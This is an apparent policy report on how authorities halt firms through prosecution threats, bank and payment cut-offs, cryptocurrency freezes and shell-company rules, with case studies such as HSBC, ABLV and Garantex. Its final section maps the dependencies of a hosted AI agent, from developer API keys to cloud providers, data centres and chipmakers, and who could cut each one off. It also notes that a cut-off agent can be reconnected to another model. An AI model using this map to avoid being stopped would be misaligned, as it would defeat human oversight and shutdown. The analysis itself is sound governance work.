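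In 2005 KPMG, another of the big audit firms, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters that had helped wealthy clients evade at least $2.5 billion in tax. Andersen's collapse had left only four large audit firms, which made it harder for prosecutors to threaten another with closure. An indictment might have reduced them to three, and many companies would then have struggled to find an auditor, since one firm usually cannot both audit a company and sell it certain other services. Prosecutors gave KPMG a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) and a $456 million penalty.

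### HSBC and the problem of credible threats

The most controversial DPA went to HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, in December 2012. HSBC admitted that its poor controls had allowed drug traffickers to launder at least $881 million through its American bank, and that it had processed payments for customers in Iran and other countries under sanctions. It paid about $1.9 billion and agreed to five years of outside monitoring.

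A conviction for money laundering would have required a federal regulator to hold a hearing on whether to end the American bank's charter. Officials worried about how this might affect the wider financial system. In 2016 the Republican staff of a House of Representatives committee reported that the department's money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecution and that senior officials had overruled them. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, had also written to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, warning that a harsh approach could spread financial instability.

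Those fears may have been exaggerated. The law required a hearing rather than closure, and TD Bank's American business later kept its licence despite its guilty plea. But the officials' caution in 2012 was understandable, because they had just lived through a financial crisis and had no recent guilty plea by a bank of HSBC's size as a precedent.

The department was less cautious with Wegelin, Switzerland's oldest bank. Wegelin had already sold most of its business to another Swiss bank when prosecutors indicted it in 2012 for helping Americans evade tax. It pleaded guilty in January 2013, three weeks after the HSBC deal, and announced it would close. By then its closure posed no threat to the financial system.

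HSBC's American charter met most of the conditions for an effective chokepoint. The bank needed the charter, could not easily replace it and could not hide from the regulator. But the authorities were unwilling to revoke it. Authorities may leave a legal control unused because too many other people depend on the target, and a well-informed target knows this.

The threat of closure is a weaker deterrent when a firm doubts that the government would carry it out. Suppose a bank can earn $100 million by ignoring suspicious customers, and losing its charter would cost it $10 billion. If its directors think there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the government would revoke the charter, the expected cost is $50 million and the misconduct still pays. A $300 million fine with a 50 per cent chance of being enforced has an expected cost of $150 million, which is more than the bank would earn. *Corporate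 Crime and Deterrence* (Hamdani and Klement, 2008) describes the common belief that the threat of going out of business gives firms a powerful reason to behave, but for the largest firms this depends on whether they believe the threat.

A government can make such a threat more believable by arranging substitutes in advance. The SEC's filing rules of March 2002 did this on a small scale by giving Andersen's clients time to find another auditor. Since the financial crisis, American regulators have required the largest banks to write plans for their own orderly closure. A state that wanted to be able to halt a large AI developer would similarly need to know which hospitals, banks and government offices relied on the developer's models, and what they would use instead.

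### Policy in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department has moved further away from charging companies, especially those that report themselves. In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, the head of its criminal division, told prosecutors that not all corporate misconduct warrants federal prosecution. Under the division's revised policy, a company escapes charges if it voluntarily reports a crime, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Previously, such a company had only a presumption that it would not be charged. In March 2026 the department adopted a similar policy for nearly all its corporate criminal cases. A company that keeps quiet can still face charges, but the main purpose of that threat is now to get companies to come forward.

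Boeing got an even gentler outcome without having reported itself. In 2021 it signed a DPA over claims that it had deceived regulators about the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed, killing 346 people. In 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. A conviction could have led to debarment, although the military would probably have made exceptions, as the Air Force did after 2003. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge in return for more than $1.1 billion in payments and safety spending. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, but wrote that the deal did not provide the accountability needed to keep passengers safe.

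## What happens to a firm that loses its bank or payment processor?

A firm that loses its bank or payment processor usually looks for another one, and the damage depends on how long the search takes. An online shop that can't accept cards loses most of its sales at once, and a bank that can't make payments in dollars may fail within two weeks. Andersen lost its clients after prosecutors indicted it, but a bank can close a firm's account without a criminal charge. Losing a bank can therefore stop a firm much faster than losing a charter, and the firm has less chance to defend itself beforehand.

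### Following the money

Suppose a customer in Leeds uses a Visa card to buy a £60 heater from Marlow Trading, the invented importer. Marlow's website sends her card number to Marlow's bank, called the acquiring bank, usually through a payment processor that handles the technical work. The acquiring bank sends a request over Visa's network to the issuing bank, which gave the customer her card. If the issuing bank approves, it sets the £60 aside and pays it to Marlow's bank about a day later.

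The issuing bank can refuse a single sale, for example because of Marlow's country or the code for its type of business. The processor can drop Marlow as a client. The acquiring bank can close Marlow's merchant account, which ends all card sales through that account. Visa can fine an acquiring bank or expel it from the network, so thousands of banks have to follow Visa's rules.

The acquiring bank also has money at stake, because it has to pay the refunds if Marlow disappears and its customers demand their money back. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that an ordinary shop might pay under 2 per cent of its sales for card processing, while a shop in a risky trade might pay 10 per cent or more. Banks commonly hold back another tenth of a risky shop's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and the shop can lose that money if the bank closes its account.

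Marlow also has to pay its factory in Turkey $50,000. Unless Marlow's bank has its own American branch, it needs a correspondent bank, which holds accounts for other banks. The correspondent in New York sends the dollars to the Turkish bank's correspondent through a clearing system, which settles what banks owe each other. Either correspondent can reject the payment, and the clearing system can exclude a bank. Because the payment passes through New York, American authorities have power over a sale between Britain and Turkey.

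### Identity checks and sanctions lists

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks start when a firm opens an account. The bank records the firm's registered name, number and address, and finds out who owns and controls it. American rules generally require the name of anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company, and of one person who controls it. The bank then watches for payments that do not fit the firm's business. If it suspects a crime, it must report this to the authorities and must not tell the customer about the report.

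The US Treasury publishes a list of sanctioned people and companies, and it doesn't need a criminal conviction to add a name. Americans must freeze the property of anyone on the list and may not deal with them. The same rules apply to any company in which listed owners together hold at least half the shares. A sanctioned customer cannot use the money in its account, whereas a bank that simply closes an account normally returns the balance.

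### How spam sellers got paid

The best measurement of payment as a chokepoint comes from *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study of spam by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues. To find the stage of the business at which spam sellers had the fewest alternatives, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam emails between August and October 2010 and looked for sites selling medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software. They traced these sites to 45 sales programmes, which ran the shops and collected the money while freelance spammers brought in customers for a commission.

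The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, using a different prepaid Visa card for each. Of these, 76 received authorisation and 56 went through to final payment. The card issuer told the researchers which bank had requested the money for each order, and all 76 authorised orders led to just 13 banks.

Researchers traced one spam email that advertised a site with a Russian domain name, a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page came from a machine in Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the goods arrived from India ten days later. Almost every part was easy to replace. Domain names cost less than a dollar in bulk, and thousands of companies could host a website. But opening a merchant account took days or weeks, and the researchers found no middleman who would provide one in under five days.

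Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The researchers weighted each programme by how much spam advertised it, so the banks' share of actual sales could be quite different. They also assumed that all sites in a programme used the same bank, which their test purchases supported with two exceptions. They kept placing orders for another four months, during which many programmes changed banks but only one new bank appeared.

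### What happened when the accounts closed

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for risky types of online business, and the owners of well-known brands began filing complaints against sellers of counterfeits. An owner would buy something from a suspect site and report the sale to the card network. The network would identify the acquiring bank and tell it to act against the merchant or face fines. McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, used these complaints to measure the effect of closing a merchant's account.

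McCoy and colleagues followed 40 programmes over two years and attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded. With few exceptions, an account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The table, calculated from their counts, shows where each programme's next successful sale went after one of its accounts fell out of use.

| Accounts that fell out of use | Number | Next sale at same bank | Next sale at another bank | No later sale |
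|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacy, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints clearly caused sellers to lose their banks, but most pharmacies found another. The share of pharmacy accounts with no later sale was slightly lower after complaints than without them. Software sellers did much worse, although the 38 per cent figure represents only six of 16 accounts. Some orders may also have failed because sellers had learned to recognise test buyers.

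Messages among the sellers support the result for software. In November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member later wrote that all the pirated-software programmes had closed, though at least two had survived by dropping the complaining company's products, which left it no grounds for further complaints.

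McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because the brand owner pursued every programme and every new account. A bank had little reason to accept a client who would bring it a complaint within weeks. One pharmacy spammer complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm", even though the pharmacy business was larger and richer and the complaints against it were less thorough.

The sellers who stayed in business found it harder to operate. One pharmacy programme began asking new customers for photo identification to keep out test buyers, and one of its spammers said only about a tenth of his orders now went through. Others hid what they sold. In 2010 close to 90 per cent of pharmacy payments carried the correct trade code, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70 per cent carried a false one. One software programme took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental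 agency. Visa treats false coding as a serious violation, so these accounts were easier to close than the old ones.

Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that payment pressure could also limit illegal services that knock websites offline for a fee.

### Cutting a bank off from dollars

The United States can also cut off an entire foreign bank from American banks. Section 311 of the 2001 Patriot Act gives this power to the Treasury, which delegates it to its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN must have reasonable grounds to conclude that the bank is of "primary money laundering concern", and must consult the secretary of state and the attorney general. It can then choose among five measures. Four require American banks to keep extra records or report information, and the fifth lets FinCEN ban or restrict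 correspondent accounts for the foreign bank.

On 13 February 2018 FinCEN announced a plan to use the fifth measure against ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS* (2018) accused managers of making money laundering a central part of the business and bribing Latvian officials. By ABLV's own rating, 90 per cent of its customers were high-risk, and most of those were shell companies. FinCEN also said that some customer files contained fraudulent documents and that bank employees had produced some of the false paperwork for customers' schemes, which would make the bank's identity checks largely ineffective.

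ABLV had no accounts at American banks. It reached the dollar system through other foreign banks, which had their own American accounts to protect. FinCEN had only proposed the ban, and the public had until 17 April to comment. But Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Names Latvian Bank Primary Money Laundering Concern* (2018), a law firm's note to clients, explains that banks often cut their ties as soon as they hear of such a proposal.

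Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and ABLV could no longer pay in dollars. The ECB, the central bank that supervises the euro area's largest banks, says it had Latvia's regulator impose a moratorium to give ABLV time to recover (ECB, 2018). Latvia's central bank lent ABLV €97 million and then another €200 million, according to LSM's *Regulator steps in on ABLV bank, 470 million euro payout looms*. The ECB declared the bank failing or likely to fail on 23 February, ten days after the announcement and more than seven weeks before the deadline for comments.

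ABLV Bank (2018) said it had raised more than €1.36 billion in four business days, enough to cover 86 per cent of the deposits that customers could withdraw on demand. The ECB judged that the money would run out if withdrawals continued. ABLV blamed its closure on "political considerations". It may have been right that it could repay its customers, but it is hard to see how it could have kept moving money for foreign companies without access to dollars.

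The failure also affected people who had nothing to do with shell companies. The Baltic Times' *By pay out of guaranteed compensations deposits will be completely refunded* reported that 22,830 customers, including 8,468 in Latvia, were entitled to compensation of up to €100,000 each under the deposit guarantee. FinCEN never finalized its rule and withdrew the finding in 2024, by which time ABLV was in liquidation and its owners and senior managers faced criminal charges.

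Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, survived the same treatment. In September 2005 the US Treasury accused it of laundering money for North Korea, and depositors withdrew more than $130 million in one trading day, according to the South China Morning Post's *Man who forced Pyongyang back to table*. Macau's government took control of the bank, and about $23 million linked to North Korea stayed frozen. The bank lost much of its international business but kept operating. Macau Business' *Lifting of US sanctions on Delta Asia Bank* reports that the United States lifted its measure after 15 years.

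The cut-off was also hard to reverse. In 2007 the United States agreed to return North Korea's money as part of nuclear negotiations, but commercial banks were afraid to handle the transfer. The money finally moved through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank.

FinCEN used a similar power in June 2025 against two Mexican banks, CIBanco and Intercam, and a brokerage, Vector. It accused them of laundering money for drug cartels, which they denied. Mexican regulators took over their management the next day, and by October CIBanco was in liquidation.

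### WikiLeaks

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, lost most of its payment channels in December 2010, soon after it began releasing American diplomatic cables. PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and Bank of America stopped handling donations to it. No court had ordered them to, and the US Treasury said the next month that it lacked the evidence to sanction WikiLeaks.

WikiLeaks said in October 2011 that the payment blockade had cost it 95 per cent of its revenue, though it was appealing for donations at the time and so had a reason to emphasise its losses. It suspended publishing to focus on raising money, but in February 2012 it began releasing emails from the intelligence firm Stratfor, and it was still publishing major leaks in 2016. It had savings, a German foundation that could accept bank transfers, and a bitcoin address announced in June 2011.

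WikiLeaks also won in court in 2013, when Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor, a company that processed Visa payments, to reopen the account that collected its donations. Valitor's refusal is a little odd because it evidently accepted some other controversial customers. It processed four of McCoy and colleagues' test purchases from online pharmacies.

WikiLeaks survived mainly because it needed much less from the payment system than a spam pharmacy did. Volunteers helped it publish cheaply, and its supporters were willing to learn how to send bitcoin, whereas someone who wants cheap pills will probably go to a different website.

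### Lawful customers

A customer who loses a bank account often gets no explanation or hearing. The bank may have a good reason not to explain, since it cannot reveal that it has reported a suspected crime. But the customer has no way to correct a mistake, and other banks may turn them away too.

In the United States, this dispute is often about Operation Choke Point, which the Justice Department started in 2013. The department subpoenaed more than 50 banks and payment processors, looking for those that had ignored signs of consumer fraud, such as an unusually high rate of reversed payments. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina paid $1.2 million to settle one case. Critics said the real aim was to cut off banking for lawful but unpopular businesses, especially payday lenders, who make small, expensive, short-term loans. They pointed to a 2011 list of risky merchants from the Federal Deposit Insurance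 Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, which included payday loans, pornography and ammunition sales alongside Ponzi schemes.

The FDIC replied in 2013 that banks which managed the risks properly were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving lawful merchants. The Justice Department said it was pursuing fraud rather than whole industries. The FDIC's inspector general later found that the agency had played little part in the operation, but that the list had given banks the impression that the FDIC disapproved of those trades. That impression seems the more serious problem, because a bank earns little from a small payday lender and could lose a lot by annoying its regulator, so a hint of disapproval may be enough for the bank to close the account. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department had ended the operation by 2017.

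President Trump took up the complaint in August 2025 with an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. He told regulators to remove "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will make a bank look bad, from their guidance. He also told them to identify banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business, and to punish those banks where appropriate. In October the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a rule that would stop their examiners from penalising banks over reputation risk or pressing them to close accounts because of a customer's political views. In December the OCC, in a preliminary review, accused the nine largest national banks of restricting service to lawful industries, including oil, firearms and cryptocurrency, between 2020 and 2023.

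These changes leave sanctions and the duty to report suspected crime in place, so a regulator can still object to a customer on those grounds. They would have been little help to WikiLeaks, because most of the companies that dropped it were not banks. Banks can still decide that checking a risky customer costs more than the customer is worth. The order may also lead some banks to keep customers they have good reason to distrust, because they fear a penalty for closing accounts.

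To allow customers more time, Britain generally requires banks to give 90 days' notice before closing an account and to explain their reasons. The rule applies to contracts made since 28 April 2026, with exceptions for suspected crime. A lawful firm can use the notice period to find another bank.

### Can cryptocurrency replace a bank?

Bitcoin lets people make payments without a bank. Whoever holds the private key, a secret number that authorises transfers, can move the coins. Software can hold the key as easily as a person can, and nobody checks the holder's identity. But landlords and suppliers usually want ordinary money. To get it, the holder normally has to sell the coins through an exchange, and exchanges in most large economies must carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks and can freeze accounts.

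Many users now prefer stablecoins, tokens whose issuer promises to keep each one worth a fixed amount, usually a dollar. Stablecoins avoid bitcoin's price swings, but Tether and Circle, the two largest issuers, can freeze their tokens by adding the holder's address to a blocklist in the tokens' software. The holder still has the private key and can see the tokens but cannot move them. The GENIUS Act, an American law of July 2025, requires issuers licensed under it to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order.

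Tether said in February 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion of its tokens over links to crime, mostly since 2023. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025 alone, about 84 per cent of it in stablecoins. The two figures are not directly comparable because the same token can pass through several illicit addresses in a year, but issuers probably stop only a small part of illicit stablecoin traffic.

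Some issuers do not intend to help freeze tokens. Much of the 2025 total came from A7A5, a rouble-backed token closely linked to the network around Garantex, a sanctioned Russian exchange. The token's issuer is in Kyrgyzstan and has little reason to obey an American freeze order.

Thieves can also move faster than the people trying to stop them. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, mostly in ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. Bybit publicly asked other companies for help and offered rewards for freezing the money. Two months later its chief executive said that 68 per cent of the money was still traceable, companies had frozen less than 4 per cent, and about 28 per cent had "gone dark", much of it through services that mix different people's coins together.

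Cryptocurrency therefore weakens this control most for people who mainly need to store or move money, such as thieves and firms that trade with partners under the same sanctions. It is less useful to a shop that sells to the public. When the spam sellers lost their card accounts, some tried bitcoin in 2012, but it did not save their businesses, according to all the reports that McCoy and colleagues collected. Far more people own cryptocurrency now, but most shoppers still pay by card.

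## How do firms carry on after losing one legal identity?

A business can outlive the company that ran it, because its staff, customers and equipment remain after the company is removed from the register. The Sugar Trust's owners, for example, carried on through a New Jersey company. Many businesses already have several legal identities, so they don't have to start again when an authority removes one.

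### Groups, shells and phoenixes

Most large businesses are corporate groups, in which a parent company owns subsidiaries. Each subsidiary is a separate legal person, and the parent normally doesn't have to pay the subsidiary's debts. Suppose Marlow Trading, the invented heater importer, belongs to Marlow Holdings, which also owns the brand and the warehouse. If a court winds up Marlow Trading, the liquidator can share out the £2 million in its bank account but has no claim on the brand or the warehouse. Marlow Holdings could set up another importer the following week. Courts seldom disregard this separation, though they may when, for example, someone uses a company to evade an existing duty. Groups also have ordinary uses, such as stopping a risky venture from ruining a sound one.

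*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, says that shell companies, which do no real business, are mostly lawful. One costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up. Shells become a problem when nobody can trace them to the beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls the company. The company's papers may name only a nominee director, who formally holds the post while someone else makes the decisions.

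In December 2009 the Thai authorities searched a plane in Bangkok and found North Korean weapons bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company, SP Trading, had leased the plane, and its only director on paper was Lu Zhang. A New Zealand court convicted her of 74 counts of giving a false address but soon released her, because she clearly knew nothing of any other crime. According to Findley and colleagues, GT Group, the business that had set up the shell, otherwise broke no New Zealand law. Neither the company nor its director led investigators to whoever had ordered the flight.

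A phoenix company is the same business reopened under a new company, often with the same managers and premises, after the old one failed without paying its debts. This can be legal and even useful. If Marlow's director makes the best offer for its stock, the liquidator may sell to her, and the householders are no worse off than if a stranger had bought it. It is an abuse if she takes the stock for less than it is worth before the liquidator arrives, or moves the business to a new company every few years to avoid paying tax and wages. In a 2018 report for Australian government agencies, PwC estimated that illegal phoenix activity there cost between A$2.85 billion and A$5.13 billion a year. British law bars directors of a company that went into insolvent liquidation from reusing its name, or a similar one, for five years, with some exceptions. A director who breaks this rule becomes personally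 liable for the new company's debts.

### How easy is it to buy an anonymous company?

People who want a shell company usually go to a formation agent, which may be a law firm, an accountant or a specialist that files the papers for a fee. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, says countries must make sure the authorities can find a company's beneficial owner. In practice, whether the authorities can do so depends on whether the agent asked the customer for identification.

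Findley and colleagues tested this by posing as customers. They used Google to find 3,773 agents in 182 countries and sent them 7,466 emails from 21 invented consultants, who each wanted a company and asked what documents the agent would need. They varied the emails at random, and the ordinary version came from a low-risk country such as Sweden or New Zealand. In other versions, the consultant worked on government contracts in a country with a reputation for corruption, or advised Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, which international guidelines treated as a warning sign of terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the FATF's rules, and some offered extra money for confidentiality.

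In 48 per cent of their replies, the agents did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of an official photo document, and in 22 per cent they asked for no identification at all. Counts in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) imply that they asked for certified documents in only about a quarter of replies. In the replies that fit neither description, they refused the business.

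The researchers also calculated that a customer would have to approach an average of 7.8 agents in the rich countries of the OECD, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens before one offered a company with no identity check. The 2022 paper gives around 10 for the OECD, probably because it includes a large American sample in which most agents never replied. On either figure, tax havens complied much better than the OECD countries that complain about them. No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an anonymous company. Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, also found that agents in OECD countries complied less than those in developing countries. Since poorer countries enforce the rules better, cost is probably not what stops the richer ones.

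The next table shows how the wording of the email affected the number of agents a customer would have to approach.

| Email | International sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Corruption risk | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Terrorist-financing risk | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Mentions the FATF's rules | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Mentions penalties | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Offers extra money | 16.6 | not tested |

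Agents treated customers who posed an obvious corruption risk much like ordinary ones. Reminding agents of the rules made little difference, so ignorance was not the main problem. Warning them about penalties had a statistically clear effect only in the United States, where the email named the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority. Elsewhere the email named the FATF, which few agents would expect to hear from. When offered extra money, fewer agents asked for certified documents. Fewer also made completely anonymous offers, but that apparent fall could have been chance.

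About half the international emails and more than three-quarters of the American ones got no answer. If agents were using silence to turn away suspicious customers, the system would work better than these figures suggest. To check, the researchers asked the silent agents a harmless question about whether they were still in business. More than 90 per cent ignored that too, which suggests that most were not screening out suspicious customers. The researchers also never bought a company, so they would have missed any agents who asked for a passport only before completing the sale.

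The tax havens' score means that each agent has about a 4 per cent chance of offering an anonymous company. Even so, a customer who emails 50 agents has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one offer, if the agents decide independently. Agents under the same strict regulator will tend to refuse together, but the customer can write to agents in another country.

Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws. They report that the worldwide average fell from 11 approaches to 10, so anonymous companies had become slightly easier to find. They put little weight on such a small change, partly because the two groups of agents were different, but they found no sign of improvement.

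### Garantex and Grinex

Garantex, an exchange where people traded roubles for cryptocurrency, survived the loss of its licence and US sanctions before authorities seized its servers. It started in Estonia in 2019 and lost its licence there in 2022, according to Finance Magnates' *US Sanctions Russia's Crypto Exchange, Executives Over $100 Million in Illicit Transactions*. The United States sanctioned it that April, but it kept operating from Moscow. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation* alleges that it moved its funds to new addresses every day so that American exchanges would not recognise them. It processed at least $96 billion in transactions between April 2019 and its closure.

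On 6 March 2025 the US Secret Service seized three of Garantex's web addresses, and German and Finnish police seized its servers. American authorities froze more than $26 million and charged two administrators, Aleksej Besciokov and Aleksandr Mira Serda. Tether, the stablecoin issuer, had blocked Garantex's wallets two days earlier. Global Ledger's *Same Garantex Different Sauce. New Russian Exchange Grinex Launched* puts the blocked money at about $28 million, some of which is probably also counted in the American figure. Garantex handled over $14.5 billion in 2024, or around $40 million a day, so the freeze covered less than an average day's business. Investigators had also obtained copies of its customer and accounting databases, which may prove a more serious loss.

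Less than a week after the seizure, by 11 March, a new exchange called Grinex was offering A7A5, a rouble-backed token from Kyrgyzstan. Garantex customers began to find their balances there on 12 March, and Grinex had received more than $29 million by 14 March. The speed suggests preparation, and Garantex had already been moving money into A7A5 since February. CryptoPotato's *Garantex Successor Grinex Collapses Days After Coordinated Wallet Exploit* reports that Grinex was set up in December 2024, while Finance Magnates dates its formation to after the seizure. They could both be right if the owners registered the company in December and began using it in March.

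Grinex gave Garantex customers A7A5 credits equal to their frozen balances. Customers could recover their money by following Garantex to its new name but not by moving to a rival, which gave them a reason to stay that Arthur Andersen's clients did not have.

Global Ledger (2025), a Swiss firm that traces cryptocurrency, identified Grinex as Garantex's successor within days. It followed A7A5 tokens worth roughly $50 million from Garantex's wallets to one at Grinex. Someone had destroyed the tokens and issued a slightly smaller amount with no transaction history, but the two steps were only ten minutes apart. Global Ledger also noticed that the two websites looked alike, and a Grinex manager told its researchers that customers were visiting Garantex's office to move their funds. The tokens and the manager's statement are better evidence than the websites, which are easy to copy.

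The US government took much longer to act. It sanctioned Grinex on 14 August 2025, five months after the exchange appeared, along with three executives and six associated companies in Russia and Kyrgyzstan, according to The Record's *US updates sanctions on Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex*. By then Grinex had processed billions of dollars. The delay was very long compared with a gap of five days, even allowing for the fact that a tracing firm can publish its suspicions at once while the Treasury needs a case that could survive a challenge in court.

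Grinex kept operating for eight months after the sanctions. TRM Labs' *Sanctioned Russian Exchange Grinex and Kyrgyzstani Exchange TokenSpot Hit* reports that on 16 April 2026 Grinex announced the theft of about $15 million from its users and suspended operations. It blamed Western intelligence services. The Insider's *Sanctioned Russia-linked crypto exchange Grinex says over $10 million stolen in cyberattack* cites Transparency International Russia, an anti-corruption group in exile, which lists Exved, MKAN Coin and Indefiti among the other services that grew out of Garantex.

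### What the people behind a firm cannot leave behind

Besciokov could help replace a website, but he himself remained under indictment. The charges against him and Mira Serda carry up to 20 years in prison. He lived in Russia, where American police could not arrest him, but the law firm Willkie (2025) notes that he was reportedly arrested in India soon after the United States published the charges. He died in custody that August. Mira Serda remained free, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest. Managers in a country that will not extradite them can keep working, but they risk arrest whenever they travel abroad.

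Director bans also apply to the person, whatever the next company is called. In Britain, someone who runs a company while banned can go to prison for up to two years and may have to pay the company's debts. Since 2021 the Insolvency Service has also been able to investigate directors of companies that no longer exist. Before then, directors could often avoid an inquiry by letting the registry strike the company off. A banned director can still get around the ban by putting a spouse or friend in the post and continuing to give the orders.

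A director's property may also be at risk. Banks that lend to small companies often ask the director for a personal guarantee. If Marlow's director guaranteed a £300,000 loan, she still owes whatever the liquidation did not repay, and the bank can ask a court to order the sale of her house. Shell companies make property harder to find, but the property stays where it is. Teodorin Obiang, the son of Equatorial Guinea's president, owned a $35 million mansion in Malibu through Californian shell companies, according to Findley and colleagues. In 2014 he settled a corruption case with the US Justice Department and agreed to sell the mansion.

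A director keeps her reputation when she moves to a new company. A supplier who lost £50,000 when Marlow failed will probably want cash in advance from her next company, and a bank may refuse to lend to it. Whether a firm can carry on also depends on whether its staff stay together. Andersen's staff dispersed to its rivals, whereas Garantex's team could keep its office and customers because Russia did not shut it down.

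### Registers of beneficial owners

All these personal penalties depend on knowing who is behind the new company. A beneficial-ownership register is meant to show this by recording the people who own or control each company. An investigator looking into an unfamiliar company could then see that its owner had run the three companies before it.

Britain opened a public register in 2016 but did not check what companies entered. Findley and colleagues found entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. In November 2025 Britain began to require directors and beneficial owners to verify their identities, and gave existing companies a year to comply. This should remove invented people but will do less about nominees, because a friend who lends his name to a fraudster can verify his identity with his own passport.

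The United States, by contrast, has narrowed its ownership reporting rules. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury's FinCEN, for a database closed to the public. The duty began on 1 January 2024, and FinCEN expected it to cover more than 32 million companies. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, as Haynes Boone's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers* (2026) explains. A final rule that took effect on 14 August 2026 made the exemption permanent. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones.

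The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) presents the change as relieving millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security. The requirements did burden companies, nearly all of which had nothing to hide. But the exemption leaves a gap, because a foreign owner who wants to stay hidden can form a company in Delaware instead of registering a foreign one. American agents were also among the worst in the original experiment, with 41.5 per cent of those who replied asking for no identification.

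The act is still law, and Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* suggests that the exemption for American companies may not be permanent. A later administration could try to restore the duty to report owners, but it would have to collect much of the information again, because FinCEN plans to delete what it holds on Americans. In the meantime, an investigator who wants to know who owns a Delaware company can ask its bank, if it has an American account, or the agent who formed it, though the agent may never have asked who the owners were.

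## What does a hosted AI depend on, and who can cut it off?

A hosted AI agent depends most directly on an account with the model's developer, who can close it in minutes. The developer depends on data centres, which need electricity, network connections and specialised chips. Any of these suppliers can harm an AI business by refusing to supply it, but only some can stop an agent that is already running. A ban on chip sales, for example, mostly limits how many agents the target can run in a few years' time.

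### From the account to the chip factory

Suppose Marlow Trading, the invented heater importer, uses an AI agent to order stock. A program on Marlow's computer keeps the passwords, the list of tasks and a record of the work so far, while the model runs on its developer's servers. At each step, the program sends the record to the developer's interface with a secret key that identifies Marlow's account, and the model returns the next action, such as an email to the factory in Turkey. If the developer cancels the key, the next request fails and the agent stops before finishing its task.

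Marlow still has the program and the record, and can often connect them to another developer's model by changing a few lines of code. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received nearly 90 per cent of what businesses spent on model interfaces in 2025. These three firms could fairly easily refuse the same customers, but sanctions lists are the only shared lists they must obey. Marlow could also rent an open-weight model from one of many smaller hosts.

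Most developers rely on large cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60 per cent of the world cloud infrastructure market in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. A provider that shut down a developer's servers would stop every agent running on them, although the biggest developers rent from several providers and could move some of the work. A provider may also be reluctant to cut off a developer, because it would lose a major customer and perhaps damage its own investment. Heim, Fist and colleagues note in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that prominent AI companies either run their own data centres or have partnerships with the cloud giants, as OpenAI does with Microsoft.

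There are many more data centres than large cloud companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 sites with enough power for a large training run, though only a minority held AI chips. A site usually has one local electricity company and several network carriers. If the power fails, batteries can run the servers for some minutes, and diesel generators can often run them for a day or more. A developer with other sites can redirect its customers' requests to them.

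Nvidia designs most of the AI chips in use, but its dominance is weakening. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia has 39 per cent of future computing agreements with leading AI developers, down from more than 80 per cent in 2023–2025, as developers turn to their own chips and to rival suppliers. This shift does much less to reduce dependence on chip manufacturers, because Nvidia and most of its rivals use the same one, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC received about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits.

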